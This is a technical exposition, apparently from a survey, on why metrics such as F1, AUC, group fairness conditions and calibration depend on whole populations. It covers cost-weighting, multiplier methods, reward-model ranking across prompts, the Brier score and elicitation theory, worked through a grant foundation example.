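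Training a new classifier for every value of $t$ is slow on large datasets. Narasimhan and colleagues developed two algorithms that instead process one example at a time and adjust the weights as they go. STAMP, which handles F1 and other pseudo-linear measures, alternates between improving the classifier under the current weights and updating the weights to match the improved classifier. It comes within $\epsilon$ of the best value after a number of single-example updates proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. SPADE handles measures such as the lower of the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives. It keeps a weight for each class and shifts weight towards the class that is doing worse. For most of the measures studied, SPADE's error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, the same rate as for an ordinary decomposable loss.

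In experiments, the two algorithms were often at least ten times faster than earlier methods and about as accurate or better. The guarantees hold for linear models and use a smoother reward in place of the count of correct answers, so they don't directly apply to a language model. They show that a learner can improve a non-decomposable measure from one labelled example at a time, as long as it adjusts the weight on each example based on the classifier's overall performance.

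*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same device to divide computation among a batch of questions, maximising the number answered correctly within a fixed average budget. Given a penalty $\lambda$ per unit of computation, the system can treat each question separately, choosing the amount of computation that maximises expected accuracy minus $\lambda$ times the computation used. The penalty plays the role of $t$, and its right value depends on the whole batch.

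### AUC and pairs of cases

AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, without fixing a cut-off. The name stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the share of negatives accepted as the cut-off moves. It also equals the share of positive–negative pairs in which the positive case has the higher score, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUC}(f) = P\big(f(x^+) > f(x^-)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(f(x^+) = f(x^-)\big).$$

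The foundation's pool of 230 positives and 770 negatives has 177,100 such pairs. Each pair contributes a fixed amount once the model has scored both members, so AUC is an average over pairs rather than over single cases. Raising one good application's score from 0.6 to 0.7 improves AUC if some negatives have scores in between and leaves it unchanged if none do.

Feedback on single cases can still lead to the best possible AUC. Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, show that a scoring function maximises AUC exactly when it ranks cases by their true probability $\eta$ of being positive. A case's $\eta$ doesn't depend on the other cases, so a model that learns it case by case ranks the cases correctly without comparing pairs.

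The loss has to be a proper scoring rule, meaning that the expected loss is lowest when the predicted probability is correct. *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (Agarwal, 2012) shows how small the loss must be to guarantee a good ranking. A loss is $\lambda$-strongly proper if predicting $\hat\eta$ when the true probability is $\eta$ raises the expected loss by at least $\frac{\lambda}{2}(\hat\eta-\eta)^2$. The logistic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label, meets this condition with $\lambda = 4$.

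The proof has two steps. The shortfall in AUC is at most the average error in the predicted probabilities divided by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of positives. Strong properness then limits the average error in terms of the excess loss, meaning the amount by which the model's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible. For the logistic loss, the result is

$$\mathrm{AUC}^* - \mathrm{AUC}(f) \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\,p(1-p)}\sqrt{\text{excess loss}}.$$

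If half the cases are positive, an excess loss of 0.001 guarantees an AUC within 0.09 of the best. If 1% are positive, the same excess loss gives a bound of 2.3, which guarantees nothing because AUC never exceeds 1. The ranking may still be good, but a low average loss doesn't prove it.

The alternative is to train on pairs directly, using a loss that depends on the difference between two scores. Gao and Zhou prove that the logistic and exponential versions are consistent with AUC, meaning that minimising the loss also maximises AUC. The popular hinge loss, which stops penalising a pair once the positive case leads by one point, is not consistent. For any two cases with different probabilities of being positive, the expected hinge loss is lowest when the likelier one leads by exactly one point. Three cases can't all be one point apart, because if the first leads the second by one point and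 the second leads the third by one, the first leads the third by two. Minimising the hinge loss over all pairs can therefore give the wrong ranking, even though minimising it for any single pair ranks that pair correctly.

Gao and Zhou also show that, with unlimited data, the exponential loss on pairs is equivalent to the exponential loss on single cases. The form of the feedback matters less here than whether it reveals the order of all the cases.

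### Ranking across prompts

The logistic loss on pairs, $\ln\big(1+e^{-(f(x)-f(x'))}\big)$, has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss for reward models. Bradley–Terry training is therefore well suited to learning a ranking, but if it only compares responses to the same prompt, adding a constant to all of one prompt's scores doesn't change the loss.

A reward model can rank every same-prompt pair correctly and still have an AUC far worse than guessing. Suppose a hard prompt has one correct response and nine wrong ones, and an easy prompt has nine correct and one wrong. The model gives correct responses 4 points and wrong ones 3 on the hard prompt, but 2 points and 1 point on the easy prompt. Its AUC over all 20 responses is 0.19, because the nine wrong responses to the hard prompt outscore the nine correct responses to the easy one. Adding two points to every score on the easy prompt would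 raise the AUC to 1 and leave the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged.

Conversely, a score can have a high pooled AUC but be no better than chance within each question. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, describe a score that is 1 for all ten responses to an easy question, nine of them correct, and 0 for all ten responses to a hard question, one of them correct. Its pooled AUC is 0.9. They found a milder form of this problem in practice. Across five reasoning models and four measures of a model's certainty, certainty always separated easy questions from hard ones better than it separated right answers from wrong ones to the same question. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a similar gap for AI judges, whose overall agreement with the correct labels can overstate how well they pick the best of several responses to one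 prompt.

The constants matter a great deal for a shared cut-off or budget. In the selection experiment with 378 prompts, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski divided each reward model's shortfall from the best possible selection into two parts. Choosing the wrong number of responses from each prompt accounted for 0.36 to 0.48 rating points, and misordering responses within prompts for only 0.04 to 0.06. Part of the shortfall is noise in the ratings, because one annotator rated each response, but the difference between the two parts is large.

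Dividing attempts among questions shows why the levels have to be comparable. If a model has probability $p$ of solving a question on each try, *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the value of another try after $k$ tries as $p(1-p)^k$. For a question with $p=0.5$, the first four tries are worth 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. For one with $p=0.1$, the first try is worth 0.1, so the system should switch to it after three tries at the easier question. This calculation is meaningless if the estimates for the two questions are on different scales.

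One way to determine the constants is to compare responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* tested this with 40,000 simulated comparisons per experiment. Reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs picked better responses than those trained on same-prompt pairs. The gain was largest when the responses to each prompt were of similar quality, since random pairs from different prompts differ more and are easier to judge. However, the test only measured how well the models chose among responses to the same prompt. The simulated judge was also a reward model, which can score any response, whereas a person may have no stable opinion on whether a good poem is better than a good tax answer.

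Judges could also reject every response. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, treat rejection as an extra option whose score is always zero. A response's score is the logarithm of the odds that a judge would choose it over rejecting everything, so a positive score means the response is acceptable. In an experiment on film-review sentiment, a system that used this cut-off accepted 70% fewer bad responses than one that always chose the highest-scoring response. But the standard for "acceptable" varies with the prompt. Although zero can serve as the cut-off for every prompt, a score of two under a lenient standard may be worth less than a score of one under a strict standard.

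This method also depends on keeping the original proportions of acceptances and rejections in the data. If judges reject 80% of the responses they see and a developer resamples the data to make acceptances and rejections equally common, every score rises by 1.39. A response that only 20% of judges would accept is then exactly at the cut-off.

Absolute ratings can also supply the constants. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski added each prompt's average rating as a training target. Selection was about 0.11 points better with the true averages than with averages shuffled between prompts, so the benefit came from the information in the averages rather than from having an extra target. But absolute labels don't guarantee better selection. *WildReward* (2026) trained a reward model on four grades of user satisfaction, and in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's test that model's selections scored 3.24 out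 of 4, within the 3.20 to 3.33 range of the six main models.

### A known metric, true labels and a stable population

The foundation can turn F1 into penalties for errors only if it knows that F1 is the metric it wants. A common variant, F2, gives recall more weight, and its cut-off is a fifth of the best achievable F2. In the pool of strong, middling and weak applications, that cut-off is 0.13, against 0.30 for F1. An application with a 25% chance of being positive therefore belongs on the shortlist under F2 but not under F1, and no amount of labelling can settle which metric is right. If the foundation can't name its metric, it would need metric elicitation, which infers one from people's comparisons of whole classifiers.

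The labels must also be true, and they must cover the cases the model rejected. Last year's expert panel read every application, but a foundation normally learns the outcomes of only the projects it funded. It can then measure precision but not recall, because it can't count the good projects it declined. Reward-model scores don't make up for the missing labels by themselves, because the rule for F1 requires the probability that an application is good, while Bradley–Terry scores give the probability that a judge would prefer one response to another.

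The costs are right only for the population they were calculated from. Suppose next year's pool has 100 middling applications, 900 weak ones and no strong ones. The best F1 falls to 0.35 and the cut-off to 0.17, so the foundation should shortlist an application with a 25% chance, which it should have left out last year.

The right cut-off for a reward model also depends on the dataset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a cut-off for each of six models that kept 30% of the responses in one half of a dataset. These cut-offs kept 26% to 35% of the other half, but five of the six kept 46% to 60% of a related dataset. When the responses come from a policy in training, they change as the policy does, so a cut-off that suited the early responses can be wrong by the end.

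## Group fairness constraints

A foundation may also want to treat groups fairly, such as applicants from two regions. Research on fair classification has defined precise conditions for this, most of which compare group averages. As with F1, a learner can meet many of these conditions by adjusting the reward for each decision, and the right size of the adjustment depends on the whole pool.

### Parity is a property of group averages

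Demographic parity requires the model to fund the same share of applications from every group. Write $h(X)=1$ for a decision to fund application $X$ and $A$ for the applicant's group. The condition is then

$$P\big(h(X)=1 \mid A=a\big) = P\big(h(X)=1\big) \quad \text{for every group } a.$$

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal et al., 2018) describes demographic parity as a stricter version of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule", which requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate.

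Equalised odds compares groups only among applications with the same true label $Y$, which is 1 for applications worth funding and 0 for the rest:

$$P\big(h(X)=1 \mid A=a, Y=y\big) = P\big(h(X)=1 \mid Y=y\big) \quad \text{for every } a \text{ and } y.$$

Equalized odds requires the model to fund the same share of each group's good applications and the same share of each group's bad ones. Equal opportunity is a weaker condition that applies only to the good applications.

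Demographic parity and equalised odds can conflict. If 30% of one region's applications deserve funding and 20% of the other's do, a model that makes no mistakes satisfies equalised odds but violates demographic parity. Demographic parity also allows a model to choose carefully in one region and at random in the other, as long as it funds the same share of applications in each.

No single decision satisfies or violates either condition. In a region with 500 applicants, one more grant raises the funding rate by 0.2 percentage points. Whether this helps depends on the other decisions, as with the distance from a 10% funding target.

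The signed difference between two regions' funding rates is decomposable. When the regions have the same number of applications, each grant to the first scores $+2$, each grant to the second scores $-2$, and the average over all applications is the difference in rates. But the foundation wants this difference to be zero, not as high or as low as possible. The absolute difference fails the linearity test. It is 1 both for a policy that funds everyone in the first region and nobody in the second and for the reverse policy, but zero for an even mixture of the two.

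### The multiplier method

Agarwal and colleagues turn the search for an accurate classifier that meets such conditions into a series of cost-sensitive problems. They first write each condition as a pair of inequalities: a group's selection rate may not exceed the overall rate by more than a small tolerance, and may not fall short of it by more than that. Each inequality $k$ gets a multiplier $\lambda_k \ge 0$, a price for violating it. The learner then minimises

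$$L(h,\lambda) = \text{error}(h) + \sum_k \lambda_k \,\big(\text{violation of } k \text{ by } h\big),$$

where the violation is positive if $h$ breaks the inequality and negative if there is room to spare.

For fixed multipliers, this objective is decomposable. Let $\lambda_a$ be the multiplier for "group $a$'s rate is too high" minus the one for "too low", and let $p_a$ be the group's share of the data. Declining an application costs 1 if it was good and 0 otherwise. Funding an application from group $a$ costs

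$$\mathbf{1}\{Y=0\} + \frac{\lambda_a}{p_a} - \sum_{a'} \lambda_{a'}.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss from funding a bad application, and the other two are an upward or downward adjustment that is the same for everyone in the group. The division by $p_a$ appears because one decision changes a small group's rate more than a large group's. For equalised odds, the adjustment also depends on the true label.

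The algorithm starts with equal multipliers, so the surcharges begin at zero, and trains a classifier on the resulting costs. It then measures the group rates, raises the multipliers of the violated inequalities relative to the others, and trains again. Agarwal and colleagues analyse this as a game in which one player picks classifiers to lower $L$ and the other picks multipliers to raise it. Each player's average choice approaches an equilibrium, and the algorithm stops when neither player could gain more than a set amount by choosing differently. The number of rounds this can take grows logarithmically with the number of groups and quadruples when the permitted gain is halved.

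The result is a randomised classifier, which picks one of the classifiers from the training rounds at random for each decision. Randomising can satisfy a constraint that no single classifier satisfies, as with the two policies that each fund only one region. A foundation that doesn't want random decisions can try a grid of multipliers and keep the best single classifier, but that classifier will be somewhat less accurate or less fair. With more than two groups, the grid quickly becomes too large.

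The method covers any condition that compares averages over sets of cases fixed in advance. It doesn't cover predictive parity, which requires funded projects to succeed at the same rate in every group, because the classifier determines which projects are compared. According to *Fairness vs Performance* (2026), the best rule under predictive parity may turn down a group's strongest applicants, those above an upper cut-off.

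### How large the adjustment should be

Suppose two regions are equally large, with merit scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 in the first and from 0 to 0.8 in the second. Funding an application is worth its score minus 0.5. Without a fairness condition, the best policy funds every application scoring above 0.5, which is 50% of those in the first region and 37.5% of those in the second. The second rate is 75% of the first, so the policy fails the four-fifths rule.

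For two equal groups, the surcharge on one equals the discount on the other, so there is only one number to find, $\delta$. The cut-offs are $0.5+\delta$ for the first region and $0.5-\delta$ for the second. With $\delta = 0.1$, the policy funds 40% of the first region and 50% of the second, which overcorrects. The funding rates are $0.5-\delta$ and $(0.3+\delta)/0.8$, which are equal when $\delta$ is about 0.056. The cut-offs are then 0.556 and 0.444, and the policy funds 44.4% of each region. The total value of the grants falls by about 2%.

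Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) prove in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* that, if scores vary continuously, the most valuable rule has one cut-off for everyone when unconstrained and a cut-off for each group under demographic parity. *Fairness vs Performance* extends such results to goals that require only partial fairness.

Now suppose that the second region's scores later spread to the range from 0 to 0.9, perhaps because its applicants have received training.

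| Second region's scores | $\delta$ | Cut-offs | Funded, first region | Funded, second region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.8 | 0 | 0.500 and 0.500 | 50.0% | 37.5% |
| 0 to 0.8 | 0.056 | 0.556 and 0.444 | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| 0 to 0.9 | 0.056 | 0.556 and 0.444 | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| 0 to 0.9 | 0 | 0.500 and 0.500 | 50.0% | 44.4% |
| 0 to 0.9 | 0.026 | 0.526 and 0.474 | 47.4% | 47.4% |

The old adjustment is now too large. It leaves a 6.2-point gap in favour of the second region, which is larger than the 5.6-point gap in favour of the first region with no adjustment. The correct $\delta$ is now less than half its former size.

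The discount and surcharge also depend on the relative size of the groups. With the original scores, if the second region supplied only a quarter of the applications, its discount would have to rise from 0.056 to 0.079, and the first region's surcharge would fall to 0.026.

A judge who knew these adjustments could apply them to one application at a time, because each is a fixed penalty on one kind of decision. But the adjustments depend on the scores and number of applicants in both regions, which a judge can't see from a single application.

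### Constrained training and separate cut-offs

Agarwal and colleagues tested their method on four datasets of between 7,918 and 60,420 people. They trained logistic regression and decision-tree models on three quarters of each dataset and tested them on the rest. The models predicted high income, reoffending, passing the bar exam or having a prestigious occupation, and the groups were defined by sex or race. Almost all the methods they compared could greatly reduce the gap between groups with little loss of accuracy, though the loss was larger on the Dutch census data. Their own method matched or beat the others, within statistical uncertainty. One of the others, post-processing, which adjusts a trained classifier's outputs separately for each group, removed the gaps but sometimes made more errors.

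*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) reports a much larger comparison, which favours the simpler approach. Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models on six datasets, the largest with 2.3 million rows. They took the most accurate model, regardless of its fairness, and set a separate cut-off for each group. At every level of equalised-odds violation, this matched or beat all the other methods they tested, including the method of Agarwal and colleagues, which took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model. They argue that earlier studies had often compared methods built on different base models, or compared methods that achieved exact parity with methods that achieved only approximate parity.

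This result also has theoretical support. If a model's predicted probabilities are close to the true ones, setting a separate cut-off for each group is close to the best way to equalise error rates. Accurate feedback on single cases may therefore supply most of what a fair policy needs, leaving only a few numbers per group to set from the pool. However, Cruz and Hardt studied tabular census and medical data and left text for later work.

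Separate cut-offs also require knowing each applicant's group at the time of the decision. Agarwal and colleagues' method requires this only during training, although the final classifier may still use features such as a postcode as proxies for group.

### Group constraints on a reward model

Comparing a reward model's average scores across groups is one way to look for unfairness. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) did this with eight reward models and eight academic fields in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*. For each field, they collected 2,000 paper titles and had the models score the real abstracts as responses to a request to write an abstract. They assumed that expert-written abstracts are equally good in every field, so a fair model should give each field the same average. All eight models gave significantly different averages, and in each model at least 23 of the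 28 pairs of fields differed.

These gaps don't necessarily affect a policy trained on the scores, because a developer could close them by adding a constant to every score in a field without changing the best policy. The gaps matter more when a system applies one cut-off to scores from different groups.

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, apply a constraint to differences within prompts instead. Their method, FARO, trains a reward model with the usual Bradley–Terry loss plus multipliers for group constraints. For each comparison, let $y_w$ be the response that people preferred and $y_l$ the other one. The demographic-parity version computes each group's average

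$$q_i = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) \mid \text{group } i\big]$$

and limits how far it may differ from the average of a reference group. A second version is based on equalised odds, and a third compares groups within each level of a permitted attribute, such as age. The averages use probabilities instead of yes-or-no rankings, so that gradient-based training can adjust them.

Demographic parity usually compares how often each group gets a favourable outcome. Here it compares $q_i$, which measures how strongly the reward model agrees with people's choices in group $i$. The equalised-odds version sorts comparisons by whether the reward model itself ranked them correctly, so the sets it compares change during training. Agarwal and colleagues' method excludes conditions that depend on the model being trained.

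Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM, a collection of human preferences grouped by sociodemographic attributes. They then tested the models on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions designed to reveal social stereotypes, treating the answer with the highest reward as the model's choice. The table gives results for the demographic-parity version on ambiguous questions, where the context doesn't support any stereotyped answer.

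| Language model | Bias score, original | Bias score, FARO | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, FARO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 63.9% | 63.2% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 42.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 59.0% | 59.2% |

Bias fell in all three models with little or no loss of accuracy. The equalised-odds version had a smaller effect, with bias scores between 10.9 and 13.0. In a separate test on US employment data, the demographic-parity version reduced the gap between groups from 0.037 to 0.007. Its accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 87.7% for an unconstrained model.

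The BBQ comparison is with the original language model, not with a reward model trained on PRISM without the constraint, so some of the improvement may come from the preference data rather than the constraint. The experiments also used the reward models to pick or rerank answers, whereas in RLHF a policy would train against them.

### From a fair reward to a fair policy

To bridge this gap, Choi and colleagues offer a theorem that a policy trained on a FARO reward is at least as fair as one trained on an unconstrained reward, up to a small error. In the proof, they correctly note that a larger difference in reward between two responses leads to a larger difference in the policy's probabilities. They then conclude that a smaller group disparity in the reward produces a smaller group disparity in the policy, which doesn't follow if the policy's disparity is measured in the decisions people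 receive.

Two regions are enough for a counterexample. Suppose judges prefer "fund" on 60% of applications from the first region and 30% from the second. For every application, a reward model gives the judges' choice a probability of 60% in the first region and 80% in the second, so the regional averages of this probability differ by 20 points. Suppose also that the reference model funds half of all applications at random and that the weight $\beta$ of the KL penalty is 1. The best policy then makes the judges' choice with the same probability that the reward model gives it. It funds $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 52\%$ of applications from the first region and $0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 38\%$ from the second, a gap of 14 points.

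Raising the first region's probability to 80% makes the reward model satisfy the constraint exactly. The policy then funds 56% of the first region and still 38% of the second, so the gap grows to 18 points. With a weaker penalty, the gap approaches 30 points. The constraint has equalised how often the policy agrees with the judges, but the judges favour the first region.

The same paper also shows that the trained policy's disparity is at most the reference model's plus $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence between the two. This bound holds for any reward, fair or not, but it is uninformative once the divergence reaches 0.5, because the added term is then at least 1, the largest disparity possible.

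Equal average scores would not guarantee equal selection rates, even if the constraint applied to the right scores. If everyone in one group scores 0.6, while half of another group scores 0.9 and half 0.3, both groups average 0.6, but a cut-off of 0.5 selects all of the first group and only half of the second. *Fair Regression* (Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, 2019) therefore requires the whole distribution of scores to match across groups, which guarantees demographic parity at every cut-off.

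A more direct approach is to measure the policy's own behaviour during training. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) does this in a reinforcement-learning setting where decisions affect people's later qualifications. The algorithm divides each training batch by group, estimates the difference in long-term benefit between the groups, and includes that difference in the policy's objective. The constraint applies to the policy's behaviour, but training requires a group label for each case and comparisons across the batch.

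### Correcting a finished model's decisions

Many developers use commercial models that they can't retrain. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, leave the language model unchanged and train a small classifier on its outputs. They prompt the model for the probability of each label and each group, adjust these estimates with labelled examples, and pass them to a standard fairness algorithm, such as that of Agarwal and colleagues. Because the system predicts each person's group, it doesn't need to be given that information when it makes a decision.

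They tested this on five datasets with GPT-4o and three open models. It generally gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than the same predictions without a fairness step. It also did better than training on the open models' internal representations, partly because it gave the classifier far fewer inputs. On one income dataset, it used four numbers per person, while the smaller Llama model's internal representation had 4,096. The four numbers worked best with fewer than 1,000 training examples. With more data, their performance levelled off and the internal representations did better.

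Predicting the group usually helped, but not when the predictions were poor. On the reoffending data, the fitted predictions of race had a balanced accuracy of only 66%, compared with 50% for guessing, and leaving them out did no harm.

Unlike FARO, this method constrains the decisions people receive, so there is no gap between reward and policy. However, it works only for tasks with a fixed set of labels and doesn't make the model's free-form text fairer. It also needs labelled examples from the population it will serve. Xian and colleagues note that it is unclear whether reducing a model's general social biases improves group fairness on a particular task, since group fairness depends on that task's data.

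### Individual merit and biased judgments

In the two-region example, equalizing funding rates means declining an application from the first region that scores 0.53 and funding one from the second that scores 0.46. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) object to such outcomes in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, arguing that it is often better to estimate each person's risk or merit as accurately as possible and then treat similar people alike, whatever their group. If the groups' true distributions differ, any accurate rule will produce different rates, so a gap in rates is poor evidence of discrimination.

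Group fairness constraints can substantially worsen other outcomes. Corbett-Davies and colleagues studied pretrial detention decisions using data on 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida. When detention was limited to 30% of defendants, the rule that prevented the most violent crime detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white ones. Equalising these rates meant that 17% of those detained were people the first rule would have released. An equal number of riskier defendants went free, and violent crime by released defendants rose by an estimated 9%.

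A group fairness constraint can also harm the people it is meant to help. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) considers diabetes screening, where the best policy screens anyone whose risk exceeds 1.5%, about 85% of people overall. Screening the riskiest 85% of each racial group instead would include some people in low-risk groups who don't need screening and miss some in high-risk groups who do.

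This objection assumes that the scores measure merit correctly. Suppose instead that true merit is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both regions, but judges score applications from the second region at only 80% of their true merit. The recorded scores are then the same as in the original example. With a single cut-off of 0.5 on recorded scores, an application from the second region needs a true merit of 0.625 to receive a grant. With the equal-rate cut-offs, applications from both regions need a true merit of 0.556, and the total value of the grants is about 2% higher than with the single cut-off.

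Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove a result of this kind for equal opportunity. In their model, the training data omit some of the disadvantaged group's good candidates or mislabel them as bad. Under certain limits on noise and group size, the most accurate classifier that satisfies the constraint on the biased data is also the best classifier for the true data. For example, suppose two thirds of the group's promising-looking applications deserve funding, but only a third of the deserving ones reach the data. Bad examples then outnumber good ones by three to two, and a learner that only minimises error rejects the whole group. Equal opportunity prevents this if the other group is large, because the learner would have to reject that group's good candidates as well, which would add too much error.

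The theorem assumes that the two groups have the same true share of good candidates. Demographic parity works only under narrower conditions. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) extends the approach to other data distributions and families of classifiers, provided that the most accurate classifier is fair and robust.

Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that biased labels are a serious problem, citing arrest records that overstate some groups' offending. They recommend finding better measures of the outcome instead of imposing parity. The foundation can't tell from its recorded scores whether a gap between regions reflects real differences in merit or a 20% marking-down, because both produce the same numbers. It could find out by funding some projects from each region with the same recorded score and comparing how they turn out.

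## Calibration, which per-example scores can teach

The foundation's model also estimates each project's chance of success, and the foundation wants those estimates to be calibrated. Like group parity, calibration is a property of averages over many cases. But if someone finds out how each project turned out, a fixed score that compares each forecast with that project's outcome is enough to teach calibration, without a penalty that depends on the whole pool.

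### Calibration over many forecasts

Let $C$ be the model's stated confidence and let $Z$ be 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. The model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level $c$ that it uses,

$$P(Z=1 \mid C=c) = c.$$

The usual measure of how far a model falls short is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts $N$ forecasts into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and computes

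$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{success rate in bin } b - \text{average confidence in bin } b\,\big|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of forecasts in bin $b$. If the model says 0.9 for 100 projects and 60 of them succeed, that bin has a gap of 0.3.

A single forecast is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated. A project given a 70% chance of success either succeeds or fails, and both happen to well-calibrated forecasters. If the forecast were placed in its own bin, it would show a gap of 0.3 or 0.7, however good it was. Training a model to minimize that gap would push it toward overconfidence. If the true chance is 0.7, the expected gap is 0.42 for a model that predicts 0.7 but only 0.30 for a model that predicts 1.

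ECE also fails the linearity test. Suppose half the projects are strong, with a 90% chance of success, and half are risky, with a 50% chance. Policy A assigns 0.7 to strong projects and 0.5 to risky ones, while Policy B assigns 0.9 and 0.7. Each is wrong by 0.2 on half the projects, so each has an ECE of 0.1. If a coin toss decides which policy to follow for each project, half the projects labelled 0.7 are strong and half are risky, so 70% of them succeed, and the ECE of the mixture is zero. No fixed score for single forecasts can reproduce this result.

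### Why the Brier score works

A scoring rule assigns a loss $S(q,z)$ to a stated probability $q$ once the outcome $z$ is known. It is proper if stating the true probability $p$ always gives the lowest expected loss, and strictly proper if stating any other probability gives a higher one. The best-known example is the Brier score, $(q-z)^2$, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts.

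The proof takes one line. A success costs $(1-q)^2$ and a failure costs $q^2$, so the expected loss is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The second term doesn't depend on $q$, and the first is zero only when $q=p$.

If 70% of projects succeed, always forecasting 0.9 gives an average squared error of 0.25, while always forecasting 0.7 gives 0.21. The difference, 0.04, is the square of the gap between 0.9 and the true rate. No single outcome shows which forecast is better, and a success favours the worse one, since the squared error is 0.01 for a forecast of 0.9 and 0.09 for 0.7. But a failure gives 0.81 for 0.9 and only 0.49 for 0.7, and three failures in ten are enough to make the overconfident forecast worse on average.

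Over many forecasts, the Brier score splits into two parts. Let $a(c)$ be the success rate among forecasts with confidence $c$. Applying the formula above at each confidence level, with $a(c)$ as the true probability, gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(C-Z)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(C-a(C))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[a(C)(1-a(C))\big].$$

The first part measures miscalibration. The second part falls as the model gets better at telling cases apart, because the success rates at its confidence levels then move towards 0 or 1. The table applies this split to the strong and risky projects.

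| Stated chance, strong / risky | ECE | Miscalibration part | Telling-apart part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 / 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.7 / 0.5 (policy A) | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 / 0.7 (policy B) | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 / 0.5 (true chances) | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

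A model that always outputs 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, even though it is 20 points too low for every strong project and 20 points too high for every risky one. The Brier score is a stricter target because it is lowest only when the model outputs the true probability for each project. Such a model is also calibrated, both overall and within each region.

The coin toss shows that a decomposable score can contain a non-decomposable part. Mixing the two policies removes the miscalibration, but the mixture is exactly that much worse at telling projects apart, so the total stays at 0.19.

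The policy with the best possible Brier score is therefore calibrated, but the score does not rank policies by calibration. Policy A, with an ECE of 0.1, has a lower Brier score than the perfectly calibrated policy that always outputs 0.7. During training, a model's Brier score can fall while its calibration gets worse.

The split also helps interpret published scores. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 leading models 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.1875. Five models did worse, and the worst scored 0.367. Since the telling-apart part can't exceed 0.25, at least 0.117 of that score came from miscalibration. The best models scored 0.103, but the total alone doesn't show how much of their lead came from calibration and how much from knowing more answers.

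### Which quantities a single outcome can teach

Elicitation theory studies which quantities a learner will report correctly if it minimises expected loss. Frongillo and Kash (2018), in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, define a loss as eliciting a quantity if, for every distribution of outcomes, the true value is the only report with the lowest expected loss. They build on a necessary condition from Kent Osband, that a quantity can be elicited only if, whenever two distributions share a value of it, every mixture of them does too.

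Suppose the report $r$ has the lowest expected loss under both distributions $P$ and $Q$. The expected loss under a mixture of the two is a weighted average of the expected losses under $P$ and $Q$, so $r$ also has the lowest expected loss under the mixture. This argument again uses linearity, this time in the probabilities of outcomes rather than the policy's probabilities of responses.

The mean passes this test. For example, if two projects each help five people on average, a coin toss between them also helps five on average. A chance of success is the mean of an outcome that is either 1 or 0, so a model can learn to predict it by training on the Brier score.

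Variance fails the condition. A project certain to help nobody and a project certain to help ten people both have a variance of 0, but a project with an even chance of helping zero or ten people has a variance of 25. Any loss that makes 0 the best report for both certain projects also makes 0 the best report for the uncertain one. Satisfying the condition isn't sufficient, though. Frongillo and Kash note that the mode, the most likely value, satisfies the condition, but no loss elicits it.

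A learner can avoid the limit by reporting more than one number. The variance equals the mean of $Y^2$ minus the square of the mean of $Y$, and both means are learnable from single outcomes. For the even chance of zero or ten, these means are 50 and 5, so the variance is $50-5^2=25$. In principle, a learner can recover any quantity by first learning the whole distribution, but this may take very many numbers.

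Another way round is a loss that uses two outcomes at once. Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Observation Elicitation*, show that the loss

$$\big(r - \tfrac{1}{2}(y_1-y_2)^2\big)^2$$

elicits the variance directly when $y_1$ and $y_2$ are independent draws from the same distribution. In the example, the two draws differ half the time, when $\tfrac{1}{2}(y_1-y_2)^2$ is 50, so its average is 25. A laboratory can often repeat an experiment to get a second draw, but a foundation can't run the same project twice.

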